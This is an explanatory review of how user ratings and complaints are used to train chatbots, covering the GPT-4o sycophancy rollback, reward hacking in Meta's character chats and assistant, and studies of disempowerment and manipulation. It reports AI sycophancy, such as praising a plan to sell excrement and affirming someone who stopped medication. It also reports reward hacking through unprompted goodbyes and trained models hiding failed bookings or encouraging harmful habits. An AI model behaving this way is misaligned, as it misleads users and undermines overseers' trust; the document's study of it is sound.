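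In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write answers that met the wishes users had expressed in their complaints, then to compare these with other answers. GPT-4 often failed to prefer the answers based on users' wishes until the researchers gave it those wishes as a checklist.

### Does this answer the earlier result?

The evidence from planted errors is strong. Human annotators who checked a sample of the repairs agreed closely with the automated verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

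On real conversations kappa was only 0.24, so the rise from 70 to 89 per cent rests on verdicts that the annotators often disputed. The test also favoured revisions informed by the complaint, because the checking model had to decide whether a revision addressed that complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read it. A model that knows the user asked for a table will supply one more often, which shows that it followed the request but not necessarily that the answer improved. The unreliable verdicts also weaken the evidence that the judge failed on real conversations, because they determined which answer counted as repaired.

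Poor judging also explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. It could explain why the rewrites won only 19 and 9 per cent of the time when the reward model did not see the complaint. But they still won only 48 and 44 per cent when it did, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues never showed their judge the complaint. Poor judging does not easily explain the benchmark results either, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and rewrites did well on one. GPT-4 may have missed more improvements on the harder WildBench questions, as the link between repairing and judging suggests, but neither team tested that.

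Bad data may explain the result as much as bad judging does. If 70 per cent of the messages that Liu and colleagues' detector labelled as complaints were something else, as in their test, then many rewrites "corrected" an answer in response to a new question or a change of subject. A judge would be right to prefer a fresh attempt to such a rewrite. In that case, their result is a fair warning about using raw logs, but weaker evidence about the value of genuine complaints.

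### The vegan pasta recipe

Even a genuine complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. That request is no reason to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

They used Gemini 3 Flash to identify the complaints that should change the answer for all future users with the same question. It accepted 47.9 per cent, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of its decisions. The accepted complaints concerned problems such as factual errors and missing information, while the rejected ones were about taste or the user's own circumstances. Their experiment on real conversations used only the accepted complaints. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two kinds, so some of their rewrites probably suited only the user who complained, as a vegan recipe might. A grader that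 isn't shown the complaint is right to prefer an ordinary recipe in such a case.

Personal complaints can still be useful if the system records who made them. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36 per cent preferred concise answers and 50 per cent preferred long, informative ones. Complaints about length from these two groups would give a shared model conflicting training signals. The researchers instead had a language model summarise each person's preferences from past conversations, and trained their model to use the summaries. Providing the summary when the model answered raised its win rate for personalisation against ChatGPT's original replies from 54.6 to 62.5 per cent, but lowered its win rate for following instructions by one point.

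### Training on conversation logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models in their 2026 study, although they expect the benefits to carry over. Several teams have trained on chat logs. Complaints seem to help, but less than the headline gains suggest.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to find dissatisfied messages in WildChat, summarise what the users wanted and write better answers, which produced 20,281 pairs of answers. Training Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on a version of this data with GPT-4's answers raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, from 15.4 to 32.4 per cent. But training it on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, with GPT-4 also choosing the better answer, raised the rate to 30.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating GPT-4, and only about 2 of the 17 points came from using complaints.

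Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison without a stronger model to imitate. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its own answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained one copy of the model on each set. On a test that used real users' conversations, an automated judge preferred the complaint-trained model's replies to ChatGPT's originals 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for the other model's replies. On two standard benchmarks, the two models differed by about one point or less. This fits the finding that many complaints are personal, since standard benchmarks don't measure how well a model suits a particular user.

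The gains depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the average improvement fell from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the user-based test and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the benchmarks. But a reward model may miss the same problems that an LLM judge misses, in which case the filter removes some of the repairs that only a user could have prompted.

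In another experiment, the researchers simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong maths solutions without explaining how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. That suggests a model can learn from a complaint that only locates the error. But the researchers didn't test rewrites made without the complaints, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice at maths. The simulated users also always located the error correctly, because people had already checked every step.

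Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting and judging altogether. They use the model's own reaction to the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method goes back over the reply word by word and asks how likely the model would have been to write each word if it had known about the objection:

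$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th word (or part of a word) of its reply, given only the conversation up to that point. $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability it assigns to the same word when it is also given the user's next message. Training makes a word more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, using invented numbers, if the objection cuts the probability of continuing after "YES" from 60 to 5 per cent, $A_i$ is about −2.5 at that point. The word "YES" is as likely as before, so its $A_i$ stays near zero. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct part.

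The method also copes with some of the noise that troubled Liu and colleagues. If the next message is about something else, it hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Training on 14,000 conversations selected for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 15.5. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only to 50.7 per cent and the maths and coding score fell to 13.4. The gains from selected conversations are small, but they can't come from copying a stronger model. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs, its AlpacaEval score halved.

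The same method quickly adapts a model to one person. In a test with simulated users, a model's answers beat those of its untrained version more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. This is useful for tone and length, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable objection from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. A user who keeps objecting to refusals could gradually train the model to stop refusing.

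Shi and colleagues faced the same problem with users who wanted explicit or unfiltered content. They added the instruction "The response should be safe" whenever a model wrote a preferred answer, but they acknowledge that this is not foolproof. The instruction might stop a model from writing something plainly dangerous, but it does not help when a user objects to an accurate answer only because it is unwelcome.

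## ChatGPT in April 2025 and Meta's character chats: ratings used as reward

Users' approval can distort a model through thumbs ratings as well as typed objections. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The update had made several changes, including a new reward for good user ratings. Meta had related problems with chatbots it built for entertainment and companionship, and its researchers have published much more detail than OpenAI has.

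### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. In another, it said it was proud of someone who wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

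By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Goldman (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this post to 29 April. In a second post, on 2 May, OpenAI said it combines several reward signals in training, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal derived from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations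 and used fresher data, among other changes.

OpenAI said in an "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Its assessment therefore does not support blaming the episode on thumbs ratings alone.

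Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has given another account of how chatbots came to flatter people. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, he recalled that users objected so strongly to seeing a chatbot's notes on them, such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", that his team had to hide the notes. He linked this to a round of training in "extreme sycophancy". This is one man's anecdote and not OpenAI's explanation, but it also describes developers giving way to users who disliked how a chatbot described them.

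### How two safe changes can combine badly

OpenAI did not publish its reward scores or their weights, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the owner of a business that loses money on every sale asks for an opinion of the plan. An accurate, unwelcome answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and −0.5 on user ratings. An agreeable answer scores 0.6 and +0.5. If ratings carry a weight of $w$, the totals are:

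$$R_{\text{accurate}}=1.0-0.5w\qquad\qquad R_{\text{agreeable}}=0.6+0.5w$$

The agreeable answer wins once $w$ is above 0.4. A cautious engineer might choose 0.3. Now suppose that some other change in the same update reduces the influence of the main reward by 30 per cent:

| Weight on main reward | Weight on ratings | Accurate answer | Agreeable answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Accurate |
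| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Accurate |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 | Accurate |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | Agreeable |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the accurate answer still earned the higher reward, but with both changes the model would learn to praise the plan.

The critical weight also differs from question to question. With the main reward at full strength, it equals the gap between the two answers on the main reward divided by their gap on ratings. If a wrong answer to a sum scores zero on the main reward, ratings would need a weight above 1.0 to favour it. But if someone asks whether to send an angry message to their sister, and the main reward gives the sensible answer 0.95 and the agreeable one 0.90, a weight of just over 0.05 is enough. Ratings will therefore have the most influence on personal and open-ended questions, where the main reward barely separates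 the answers. A model's results in maths and coding could stay the same while its advice got worse.

### Why thumbs-downs gave no warning

Before the launch, OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the new version, and most of OpenAI's other tests also went well.

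Thumbs-downs were unlikely to reveal this fault, because a user who wants praise for a bad plan gives the thumbs-down to the accurate answer. In a hypothetical test, users give the old version 100 thumbs-downs, 40 of them for accurate but unwelcome answers. The new version flatters users instead, which removes those 40 but adds 15 from people annoyed by the flattery. The total falls to 75, which would count as a 25 per cent improvement.

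OpenAI also judged the update partly by the ratings it had trained the model to improve. Good ratings in the test were evidence that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better.

Flattery is also hard to spot in a single reply. A compliment that seems kind at first may seem empty after many repetitions, but people rate replies one at a time. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a podcast OpenAI (2025) released in July, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that only a small fraction of heavy users had pointed out the problem and that most people had not noticed it.

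A small test can easily miss such people. If one user in 10,000 complained, a test on 100,000 people would produce ten complaints, while a release to the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week would produce 50,000. User feedback contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update, though the company did not say whether this feedback came as ratings, written complaints or posts elsewhere.

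Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Its required pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy either, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

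In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz (2025) argued that OpenAI should at least have found out what was bothering the testers. That seems right. A vague impression is a good reason to delay an update for a few days while somebody reads the conversations, even if it is a poor reason to cancel the update.

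### Whether ratings should be a reward at all

OpenAI's first post described signals such as thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so using them in this way was probably less new than Willison thought. He was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never done so before, after collecting the ratings for years.

OpenAI had also been training on another kind of user approval. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the method in passages that the blogger ziyunli reproduced. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it were little better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's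 internal tests, but people liked the model. Because the model was popular, engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers it risky to include thumbs-ups in training at all, because nobody understands all the ways this can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, wants developers to stop using users as a source of reward. He argues that it does little harm when a model finds a shortcut to a high score on maths problems, but that finding a shortcut to users' approval means manipulating people.

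OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The results from BlenderBot 3 partly support this, since paid raters agreed with about half of the thumbs-downs. But a signal that is informative on average can still be wrong in a consistent direction on one kind of question. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such questions because it keeps changing the model in whatever way raises the score.

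Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. In the July podcast, Chen still described training the model to give replies that would get more thumbs-ups, and said that this could lead to sycophancy "if balanced incorrectly". OpenAI therefore seems to have treated the episode as a mistake in how it weighted the ratings.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good, and it planned an extra trial stage for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. These measures would probably have caught the sycophancy in the April update. OpenAI could still use ratings as a reward under them, as long as somebody checks the result by other means.

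The company also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in the podcast that OpenAI does not try to maximise the time people spend with the product but cares whether they come back three months later, which he regards as a sign of value.

Long-term measures should help against flattery that people tire of, but some people don't tire of it. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Almost any measure of loyalty would count these users as satisfied. Some may have had good reasons for their attachment, but it doesn't show whether the model gave them sound advice.

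OpenAI took this group's wishes into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of those models can choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. A setting is a better remedy for complaints about tone than a reward, because someone who wants warmth can have it without changing everyone else's answers.

Complaints also led OpenAI to examine the verbal habits of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that users found the model oddly overfamiliar after its release in November 2025, and that when staff investigated, they noticed that it kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. They traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave high scores to metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality wrote 2.5 per cent of replies but 66.7 per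 cent of the mentions of goblins, and that further training spread the habit to other styles. OpenAI removed the reward and the personality.

The users had complained about the model's manner, and finding the cause took an investigation. Lowering the score of each reply they disliked might have made the model more formal without affecting the goblins. The case also fits Shear's distinction, because the faulty reward did not come from users' ratings and its effects were mostly a nuisance.

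By 2026 OpenAI was also using complaints to choose test questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the company reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Here a complaint affects only which conversations OpenAI examines, so a user who flags a true statement can't teach the model to deny it. The figure may overstate the improvement if an older model wrote the flagged replies, because those replies were selected for their errors and even the same model might do better on a second attempt. The test also omits errors that no user noticed.

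### Five signals from Meta's character chats

Unlike OpenAI, Meta's researchers have explained in detail how ratings mislead a reward model, for chatbots that play characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released the characters widely in July 2024, starting with the model's seventh version.

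The aim was engagement, which Meta measured in week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" is how regularly the average user engaged with the characters during the week. "Depth" is the total amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. Neither measure can directly train a model, because a week's use doesn't show which reply deserved the credit. Meta therefore trained its main reward model on paid annotators' choices between pairs of replies, and also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply:

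| Signal | What the user does | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Writes again within ten minutes | Yes |
| Thumbs up | Adds a thumbs-up | Yes |
| Love | Adds a heart | No |
| Thumbs down | Adds a thumbs-down | No |
| Written feedback | Comments on the reply | No |

Nie and colleagues kept the two signals whose models performed most consistently. In a small study, those models' scores also agreed closely with the main reward model's. Meta thus dropped the thumbs-down and the written comment, the two signals most likely to identify a bad reply.

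Checking whether a signal agrees with an existing reward model is a reasonable way to detect noise, but a signal may also differ from the model because it captures something the annotators missed. Meta could have discarded such information through its choice, as an LLM judge can discard the most useful complaints, though the paper does not test this.

### Four ways the signals misled

Even the signals that Meta kept were unsuitable as a direct reward. Nie and colleagues found that training a model to maximise them would encourage reward hacking, and they describe four biases.

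When a chatbot asks users what they mean, they often save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on these ratings learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions, which would push it to guess what the user wants. Cursor's Composer instead asked too many questions, because asking them could not lower its reward. Neither reward accounted for whether a question led to a better result.

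Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when polite and flattering phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The ratings model then gives high scores to such phrases wherever they appear. Nie and colleagues liken this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, although saying farewell is a much simpler way to get a high score than agreeing with a user's bad idea.

The share of ratings that are positive also varies by activity. If 90 per cent of ratings in romantic role-play were positive, compared with 60 per cent for image requests, and both activities had the same number of ratings, a model that used only the activity to predict ratings would rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. It would look fairly accurate without assessing the replies themselves. If developers used it as a reward, a chatbot might raise its score by steering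 conversations towards romance.

Finally, the ratings models relied too heavily on earlier messages. Someone who has enjoyed the last ten replies will probably like the next one, so a model can predict the rating mostly from the user's mood, with little use of the reply it is supposed to score.

Comparing several replies to the same message partly solves the last two problems, because the replies share the same history and usually the same activity. It doesn't solve the problem with farewells and clarifying questions, because one reply may say goodbye while another asks what the user meant.

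### Version 12

In November 2024 Meta released a version that did very well on a reward model and badly with users. The researchers compare versions by win rate, which is how often the reward model gives the new version's reply a higher score than the old version's reply to the same message. They calculate it separately for messages from the public and from Meta's internal testers:

| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
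|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on public messages, but breadth did not improve and depth fell. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They say training pushed the model towards unusual replies that the reward model scored highly but had too little data to score reliably. They do not specify how much predictions of user signals contributed to this version's reward, but they cite its failure and the four biases as reasons not to use those predictions as a direct reward.

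They then decided that a win rate should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally near 60. They write that later versions stayed within this limit, but by their own figures Version 14 reached 68.1 per cent and was among the most successful. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well. In this small sample, the gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for Version 12 and at most 11 for the others in the table.

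Meta could recognise the failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward. But a character that keeps a lonely person talking all evening would raise engagement depth whether or not the conversation did that person any good.

### Choosing examples instead of rewarding replies

Meta still uses the "continue" and "thumbs up" models, but in a weaker role, as part of a method called rejection sampling. A chatbot writes several candidate replies to each message. Meta ranks them, using the models' predictions as additional scores, and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. It then trains the next version of the chatbot to imitate the kept replies.

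The method can choose only among replies the model has already written, which limits how far a bad signal can move the model in one round. Suppose a chatbot says goodbye in 1 per cent of its replies and the ranking always favours a goodbye. If Meta picks the top-ranked of four candidates, goodbyes will make up $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9 per cent, of the chosen replies. If each new version exactly copies the rate in the replies chosen for it and Meta repeats the process, the figure rises to 15 per cent after the second round and 47 per cent after the third.

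Rejection sampling thus slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Meta also uses other scores in the ranking. After the public launch, releases were three to six weeks apart, which gave engineers time to notice if a character kept saying goodbye.

### Training on "love" reactions

Another team at Meta tried using a positive reaction as a direct reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, whose users can hold down on a reply and add a heart. They do so for about one message in 1,000. (The researchers call this implicit feedback, though adding a heart is a deliberate act.)

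They chose the heart partly because it predicted whether new users would return. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 per cent lower odds. By this measure, a thumbs-down was about as informative as a heart. These are correlations, and people who arrive enthusiastic may give more hearts and stay longer.

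Han and colleagues trained a model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Every reply without one counted as a negative example, including good answers that nobody reacted to. The model was good at predicting hearts but poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely add a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

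They then trained three versions of the assistant. All had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a model trained on paid annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
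| Unsafe replies to hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million messages. The aggressive version earned about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. The moderate version's gain is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 to 19 per cent. Han and colleagues say the method largely maintains helpfulness and safety. That is fair for the moderate version's helpfulness, which fell by about 4 per cent, but not for the aggressive version's, which fell by 16 per cent.

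Both trained versions became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The moderate version did not repeat itself, but it answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, the same bias towards endings that Nie and colleagues found with thumbs-ups. Han and colleagues trained the assistant over about 10,000 steps by choosing the best of four replies, so choosing among a model's own replies was not enough to prevent this.

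The model that predicted hearts was broadly accurate, unlike Version 12's reward model, which wrongly predicted what would keep users engaged. It predicted rises of 18 and 33 per cent for the two trained versions, and the actual rises were 10 and 28. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell even as users gave its replies more hearts. Better prediction would not have fixed this, because hearts were a poor guide to whether a reply was useful. The April update to GPT-4o seems closer to this case than to Version 12, since users in the A/B test liked it.

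Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply reaches a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores together. In the example of the losing business, a minimum of 0.8 on the main reward would rule out the agreeable answer, which scores 0.6, however much users liked it. But both answers about the angry message to a sister would pass, with 0.95 and 0.90, and the choice between them would again depend on the ratings.

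## Ratings of Claude and simulated users: harm that people approve of

People ask chatbots whether to send an angry message to a relative, and some regret following the advice. *Who's in Charge?* examined how people rate such conversations, using a sample of 563,612 conversations with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved more often than usual when Claude risked distorting their judgement, but less often once they had acted on what it told them, which they often regretted.

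### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The study counts people as "disempowered" if their beliefs become less accurate, or if their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude confirms the suspicion without question, it may distort the user's beliefs. If it tells them to prioritise protecting themselves over communicating, it may replace a value they hold with one they don't. If it drafts a confrontational message and they send it as written, they may be doing something they wouldn't have done on their own.

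A transcript rarely shows what somebody values or what their partner is really like, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation's potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Over 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and a one-level error can move a conversation into or out of the "moderate or severe" group that the ratings analysis uses.

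Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, but about 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential. The table sets those rates beside the results for rated conversations, of which 79.8 per cent overall had a thumbs-up:

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential, ordinary conversations | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs that it had happened |
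|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

### Regret and gratitude

The last column covers conversations in which users' messages suggested a real effect. Some had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and told Claude "you've opened my eyes". A few ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs, and most expressed no regret. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

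People probably give negative feedback when they notice the harm. A man who sends a scripted message and gets blocked knows that something went wrong, but one who wrongly concludes that his colleagues are spying on him thinks Claude has helped him uncover the truth, so he has no reason to complain. Unlike him, the teenagers on Instagram who didn't report unwanted advances knew about them.

However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognised distorted actions and value judgements partly by expressions of regret, which naturally go with a thumbs-down, and false beliefs partly by expressions of conviction and thanks, which go with a thumbs-up. The results are good evidence that people can approve of replies that have misled them, but they don't show what share of people who follow Claude's advice later disapprove.

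Most regret probably goes unrecorded. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote and 300 wish they hadn't. If only ten return to the same conversation to say so, the researchers can find at most those ten, and a developer who trains on the ratings would see mostly thumbs-ups from the rest. The figure for value judgements may also be based on very few conversations, because the researchers found no cases of that kind among the 1.5 million ordinary ones.

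### Other explanations for the high approval

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who gave a thumbs-up to a finished script might have been just as pleased with help writing their own. People who ask Claude to validate them may also give generous ratings no matter how it replies. The same pattern appeared across all topics, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more kindly than those about code.

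Conversation length could also affect the ratings. The researchers describe severe cases lasting from 15 to more than 200 exchanges. People who dislike Claude's answers will usually leave long before the hundredth exchange, so most of those who remain like the answers. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so a user may be approving of 90 sensible replies and not the one that distorted their judgement.

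Timing may also account for some of the gap. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over roughly the same period. The researchers compared flagged conversations with the average for all months. If every flagged conversation came from June 2025 or later, the expected share of positive ratings among them would be about 82.9 per cent, three points above that average, even if the distortion had no effect on how users rated them. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

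### As simple errors disappear

The mix of conversations that people rate changes as the model improves. Suppose 10,000 ratings include 2,000 complaints about code that doesn't run and 300 ratings of conversations that might distort someone's judgement. If a better model stops making those coding mistakes, 8,000 ratings remain, and the share that involve risky conversations rises from 3 to 3.75 per cent, even though people use Claude for personal matters just as they did before.

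The change in topics can't explain the whole increase in disempowerment potential. Software made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations and personal topics a growing one, but disempowerment potential also became more common within the riskiest topics. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It continued gradually for months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

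The researchers also tested whether topics became more popular in months when Claude's conversations about them carried more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software. This is weak evidence that users prefer such conversations, because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be strongly correlated. The researchers add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked the distortion in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

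### Testing a reward model on 360 prompts

Developers don't usually train directly on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study also tested a reward model, which the researchers call a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with an opening for a bad reply, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers then instructed a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to validate users and tell them what to do, and kept the 360 conversations in which Haiku most often gave bad replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled whether each reply supported the distortion.

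In the test, called best-of-$N$ sampling, the researchers kept the reply that the reward model scored highest out of $N$, much as Meta does in rejection sampling, but did not train on the result. Suppose half the replies to a prompt are of the unwanted kind and $N$ is four. A reward model that always scored unwanted replies lower would still select one 6 per cent of the time, when all four were unwanted. A model that always scored them higher would select one 94 per cent of the time, and a model that scored both kinds alike would select one 50 per cent of the time.

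With the real reward model, the rate of such replies stayed close to its starting value as $N$ increased. This is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, perhaps because the model's training covered honesty and harm as well as what people like. But it also means that optimising against this model would not have removed the problem. A flat average can also hide strong preferences in both directions, and the prompts were deliberately unlike ordinary use.

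In some of the examples, the reward model's scores seem reasonable. In one, a user with a report due, no lunch and a pile of laundry asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that they know their own situation best. The reward model scored the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and many tired people would also prefer the first.

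The researchers count the first reply as supporting disempowerment, although telling a hungry person to eat is very different from confirming a delusion. They acknowledge that their labels were noisy and that adding a phrase such as "but you know best" could change the label for the same advice. They also accept that people may have a real and lasting wish to let others decide some things. High approval for directive answers therefore doesn't always mean that users are mistaken about their interests.

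### Training on simulated approval

Ratings of finished conversations can't show what a model would learn from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training models on ratings from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. They placed it in four settings:

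| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What earns a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support with a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encouraging the harmful habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | Hiding that the booking failed |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Persuading the user to try it |
| Politics | A view on a political question | Agreeing with the user |

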